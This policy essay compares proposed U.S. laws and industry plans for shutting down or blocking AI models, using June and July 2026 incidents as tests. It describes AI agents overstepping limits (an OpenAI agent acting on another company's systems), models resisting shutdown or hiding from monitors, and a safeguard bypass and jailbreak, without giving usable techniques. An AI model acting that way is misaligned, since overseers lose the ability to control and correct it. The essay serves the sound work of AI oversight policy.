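The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, deals with models that have already misbehaved. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (*Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu website).

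The bill applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to cut off individual users or shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security could order proportionate action if it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. A model causes such an incident if it resists a lawful shutdown, hides what it is doing from a monitor or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage also counts.

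However, nothing that happens in red-teaming or other structured testing counts. An evaluator could watch a model sabotage its own off switch in a test, and the department would still have no power to act. The press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm, but the bill requires an incident first. Outside testing, the definition is very broad. Read literally, it covers an AI office assistant that pursues a goal its owner didn't intend, even if nobody gets hurt. The developer's only protection would then be the rule that an order must be proportionate.

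The order has no expiry date. A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and must obey in the meantime. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also a bill in the U.S. House, allows action before anyone gets hurt. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it the same day with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four others. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules.

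Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could restrict the development, internal use or release of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition only covers cases where the model gives help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, commits a cyberattack or other serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

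The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination that such a risk exists. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger is too close to wait. The order lapses after 45 days at most. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The department must hand over the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. But the hearing officer works for the Secretary, so the developer argues its case before the department that issued the order.

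A final order requires a full written finding. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding on current facts. Once an order is final, the developer can challenge it in a federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Every order must state what would end it, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer a request to lift it. An order may cover only certain users or functions.

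This bill gives evaluators a larger role than the AI Kill Switch Act does. The biggest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it was doing about the recommendations, a much shorter deadline than the one for responding to NTSB recommendations. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would not have to agree with the finding.

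The verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had warned about the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. That gives it a reason to be strict with its own client.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would give the government access to models but little power to act on what it finds. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, the sponsors argue that AI's risks are growing "unchecked and underreported". The bill would require developers to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face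 fines starting at $1 million a day.

A developer that took part and did very poorly in the tests could still launch its model. It would get a report on the risks, and the department would use the results to advise Congress on permanent rules. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill includes no appeal procedure, perhaps because the test results have no direct legal consequence.

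None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on the Senate bill after its referral to committee, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows the same for Obernolte's bill. According to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026), Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of Obernolte's bill, had pushed for a committee session in September and for new language on containing models.

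Progress on related bills was also slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again.

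### What Anthropic has asked for

Anthropic has repeatedly asked for the government to have the power to block models, but on different terms. On 10 June, two days before the order against Fable 5, it proposed a system that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares to aviation regulation. Under this system, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published a proposal in which the evaluator could not block a release.

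Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the mandatory tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes that each developer have at least one independent evaluator publish a review of its tests and risk reports. Quartz (2026) reported that fines would depend on global revenue and that state rules would remain in force unless Congress passed a law at least as strict.

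A bill that Anthropic was circulating confidentially in Congress asked for much less. Politico published it on 16 October. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

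In November, Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. His plan would let the government block risky training, and would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He opposes a general pause.

Blocking training is a larger power than blocking a release. It is also harder to use well, because an official can't test a model that doesn't exist yet and would have to judge from the training plans and tests of earlier models. The three proposals don't necessarily contradict one another, since a company may ask Congress for less than it would like. But Anthropic would have to obey whatever law resulted, so the standard of proof it proposes matters more than its general support for regulation.

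### A temporary power, private audits and a contract

The Center for American Progress distrusts the Trump administration but accepts that any government may need to restrict a model. It thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Those protections would apply no matter which law officials used, and would cover models with published weights. It does not propose a standard of proof or a maximum length for an order.

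Brundage and colleagues would rely on private audits and government purchasing rules rather than give anyone a direct veto. Auditors would examine developers, including how they use unreleased models internally, and the government would approve the standards of the body that oversees the auditors. The government would also require audits for public contracts, and explicit insurance for AI risks from frontier companies that sell to it. A developer with a poor audit could still launch a model, but might lose government customers. California has moved partly in this direction. Lau and colleagues report that Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws in September to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors.

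The main advantage of this design is that officials don't need to have all the technical skill themselves. Its weakness is that a developer can ignore an audit if its private customers don't care about it, which is likely when the danger is to other people.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a contract that would give an outsider the power to stop a model. Each participating laboratory would host a supervisor paid from a common fund. The supervisor could stop only certain activities, such as a training run above a set size, the release of a model above a set capability, or the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed environment. A concern would go first to a named senior person, then to the company's board and then to an independent body, with a deadline at each step. The supervisor could impose a short emergency stop, but only the independent body could extend it, and the company would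 have a fast appeal process. The contract would still have to define how much evidence a stop requires.

Before the United States had a central bank, banks did something similar through the New York clearing house, an association that examined its members when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that failed. Banks had a lot to lose from expulsion, but an AI company could leave the agreement when a stop threatened years of work, or move the work to a country the contract didn't reach, as the paper concedes. It therefore proposes that the stops take effect only once a set number of laboratories have signed, and that investors, insurers and cloud companies insist on supervision. It also accepts that lasting oversight will need a law.

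A contract among competitors about when to hold back a product could also attract an antitrust suit. In September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over their leaders' support for slowing down, although the companies had signed no such contract.

### The proposals side by side

Amodei's plan is an outline for legislation, so a dash in the table marks something that a bill would have to settle.

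| Proposal | Who decides | What somebody must prove | How long it lasts | Appeal | What an evaluator's finding counts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | A listed incident has occurred outside testing | No limit stated | Request to the department, then a federal appeals court | Nothing on its own |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination is enough at first | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | Hearing in the department; court after a final order | A licensed verifier must report an imminent risk, but the Secretary decides |
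| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Nobody case by case; the ban is automatic | The developer refused testing or withheld materials | Until the developer complies | No special procedure | Informs the developer and Congress |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | A court | Imminent catastrophic risk | Presumably what the court orders | Presumably to a higher court | Evidence in court |
| Amodei's November plan | The government | That training is too risky | – | – | Part of mandatory outside testing |
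| Temporary power with disclosure | The executive branch | Left to Congress | Temporary; length left to Congress | Courts, and possibly Congress | Left to Congress |
| Private audits | The developer; government enforces through contracts and standards | Failure to meet the standards | Until the audit goes out of date | The developer can correct factual errors | Affects contracts and insurance |
| Stop by contract | A supervisor, then an independent body | Whatever the contract requires | A short stop that the body can extend | Fast appeal | Can lead directly to a stop |

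The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's leaked bill use the same words for what the government must prove, but they differ on who has to go to court. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary stop the model first, and the developer sues later. Anthropic's bill requires the government to sue, and the model stays on sale unless the judge acts quickly. This difference probably matters more than the wording of the standard when nobody yet knows how bad a finding is.

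### June 2026 under three of the proposals

The Commerce Department forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline about a day after Amazon told officials how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that the government had given it only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

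Under the FRONTIER Act, Howard Lutnick could still have acted that Friday, because a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. Anthropic would have received written grounds for the order, the conditions for lifting it and normally a chance to fix the problem first. That would have settled the argument over whether officials asked the company to fix the problem. The order could also have blocked Fable 5 only for security work, leaving it available for everything else.

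Anthropic would have had a good case at the hearing. Help with a cyber weapon counts under the bill only if it is not publicly available, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. The department might have replied that a separate exemption for public information covers only information available from something other than an AI model of this kind. Congress should clarify whether help from another AI model counts as publicly available, because whether a finding matters can depend on the comparison with weaker models.

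The bill would have forced the department to explain itself, but it might not have brought the models back any sooner. The Secretary could have served a provisional order on 12 June and kept it in place until 27 July, nearly four weeks after Lutnick's actual controls ended, and no court could normally have reviewed it in that time.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could not have issued an order, because the model had not caused a covered incident, even though Amazon's researchers had found a way past its safeguards. But the bill doesn't stop other departments from using other laws, so Lutnick could have sent the same letter.

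This bill fits the July break-in at Hugging Face better, because an OpenAI agent was on another company's systems, pursuing a goal nobody had given it. OpenAI could still have argued that the incident was part of structured testing. The government could reasonably have answered that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agent had left.

Under Anthropic's leaked bill, government lawyers would have needed to persuade a judge to block Fable 5. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and one issued without hearing the other side normally lasts no more than 14 days. If the bill left that route open, the government might have won a short block based on Amazon's report. The government would probably have lost once Anthropic showed that weaker models could do the same work and experts such as Katie Moussouris testified. Fable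 5 might have been offline for a few days or not at all.

That looks like the best of the three results, given what is now known about the bypass. It would have looked much worse if the technique had also enabled serious attacks, because the public would have been exposed to them while the lawyers prepared their case.

### Political abuse

Whoever can block a model can hurt the company that sells it. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee, as a "trusted partner," early access to a new model while denying it to the Democrats. It also imagines a president holding back one company's model to help a competitor that the president's family has invested in. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues more generally that control over access lets officials reward allies and punish enemies. These abuses are hypothetical,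 but the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court when the Commerce Department acted.

Refusing to create a power to block models would not prevent abuse, because officials restricted models in June without a power designed for that purpose. The FRONTIER Act tries to stop officials from using other powers this way. It would be the only means by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any other attempt.

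An official could get around this clause by giving a different reason, such as the danger of a model reaching foreign military intelligence, which Lutnick cited in June. The clause also wouldn't help much against a request like the one OpenAI accepted for GPT-5.6, since a company that fears retaliation may choose not to sue.

The 45 days before a final order leave the most room for abuse. The Secretary must send Congress a copy of a provisional order within three days but doesn't have to publish it. The Secretary would also have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, who could not veto the order. Letting a judge review provisional orders within a week or so would considerably reduce the risk of abuse. The judge might sometimes release a dangerous model by mistake, so there should be time to repeat the test before the hearing.

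### Free speech

American courts rarely let officials stop speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Courts have not settled how far this protection extends to AI. Some federal courts have treated computer code as speech in cases about encryption. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

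An order blocking a model because it can break into computer networks is fairly easy to defend, since it concerns a capability. An order based on the opinions expressed in a model's output would be much harder to defend. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly demand changes to that output as a condition of release.

A 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship in Maryland suggests how to limit that danger. The Court required the censor to go before a judge promptly and carry the burden of proof, and it allowed only a brief restraint before the judge ruled. Anthropic's leaked bill comes closest to that procedure. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the Secretary at the departmental hearing, but leaves the developer to start the court case. The Act lets developers challenge the law itself as unconstitutional at any time, but it is less clear that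 a developer could go straight to court to claim that a particular provisional order punished its model's views.

### Large companies and China

Regulation can protect the companies it is meant to restrain. Big developers can afford lawyers and auditors, and Just Security expects them to become the government's "trusted partners" while smaller companies struggle to catch up. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

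The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring licensed verifiers only for the largest companies. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no revenue threshold, so its minimum fine of $1 million a day would hurt a start-up much more than Google. But exempting small companies is risky, because their models can be dangerous too. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, even if cheaper training later lets smaller companies build equally dangerous models.

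Opponents also argue that every delay helps China. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Amodei thinks the need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. The AI Security Institute estimates that Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. By that estimate, a 45-day stop to all development would use up between a fifth and three eighths of the lead. A provisional order followed by one 90-day final order could last 135 days, which is longer than the low estimate of four months.

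A hold on release reduces the lead over China much less than a long ban on training does, because the developer can continue its research and use the model internally. The developer loses revenue, but China doesn't gain the model. Releasing it may even help Chinese developers, who can train their own models on its answers. The objection is therefore strong against long bans on training, including those that the power Amodei wants would allow, and fairly weak against a short hold on one release.

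### Whether officials can judge a model

In June 2026, ignorance of the approval requirements was a bigger problem than the slowness of political institutions that Amodei describes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6, complained that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved. In its view, the administration didn't know either.

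According to UK AISI's 2024 timings, a standard round of testing takes two to four weeks, so 45 days is long enough for a competent evaluator to repeat a finding and try the same tasks on weaker models. The American centre would need much more money to do this regularly. Officials don't have to run the tests themselves. Verifiers could do some of the work, but the FRONTIER Act gives the largest developers a year to hire one after the first suitable verifier gets a licence.

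The same bill requires the Secretary to prepare a technical assessment before issuing a final order, but only if the department has published methods for the kind of finding at issue. A department that never publishes such methods can skip the assessment. Congress could fix this by requiring an assessment in every case and naming the body that must write it.

Anthropic's leaked bill would make a judge decide whether catastrophe was imminent. Judges are no better than a Secretary at testing models, but they can hear experts from both sides and have to explain their rulings. A Secretary who also relies on experts can act faster but is easier for a president to influence. A sensible division of power might let the Secretary impose a short hold immediately and require a judge's approval to extend it.

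### When proof of imminent catastrophe comes too late

Safety advocates, by contrast, worry that a government required to prove imminent catastrophe will act too late. If a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, the attack may come months later. By the time the attack is imminent, the attacker already has the instructions, and switching off the model can't retrieve them. It can't retrieve published weights either. The AI Kill Switch Act allows action even later, since the model must already have misbehaved.

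A better guide to timing is Rosenbacke and colleagues' view that control means being able to act before the consequences become effectively irreversible. On that view, an order should come before the last good opportunity to prevent the harm, which for a dangerous open-weight model is the day before its release.

The FRONTIER Act may allow this, depending on how courts read it. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A government lawyer could argue that the risk is present as soon as a dangerous model is available, even if any attack is a year away. A developer would answer that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless. If Congress wants the broader reading, it should say so in the Act, because a Secretary who fears losing in court may otherwise wait.

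Simply lowering the standard for a shutdown would make political abuse easier. The bigger gap in the FRONTIER Act is between a verifier's advice and an emergency order. A verifier can recommend a fix, and the developer has to describe what it will do in response, but the Act doesn't itself require the developer to carry out the fix. It leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Bank supervisors have several steps between sending a letter and closing a bank, and they still acted too late at Silicon Valley Bank.

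Harrow falls into this gap. Its hospital jailbreak probably doesn't prove an imminent catastrophe or justify cutting off 400 businesses. With so few customers, Harrow is also probably too small to need a verifier. The government would need the power to order a fix within two weeks when there is evidence that the jailbreak works reliably and unlocks something weaker models can't do. Such an order could require less proof than a shutdown because Harrow would keep its customers while it fixed the problem.
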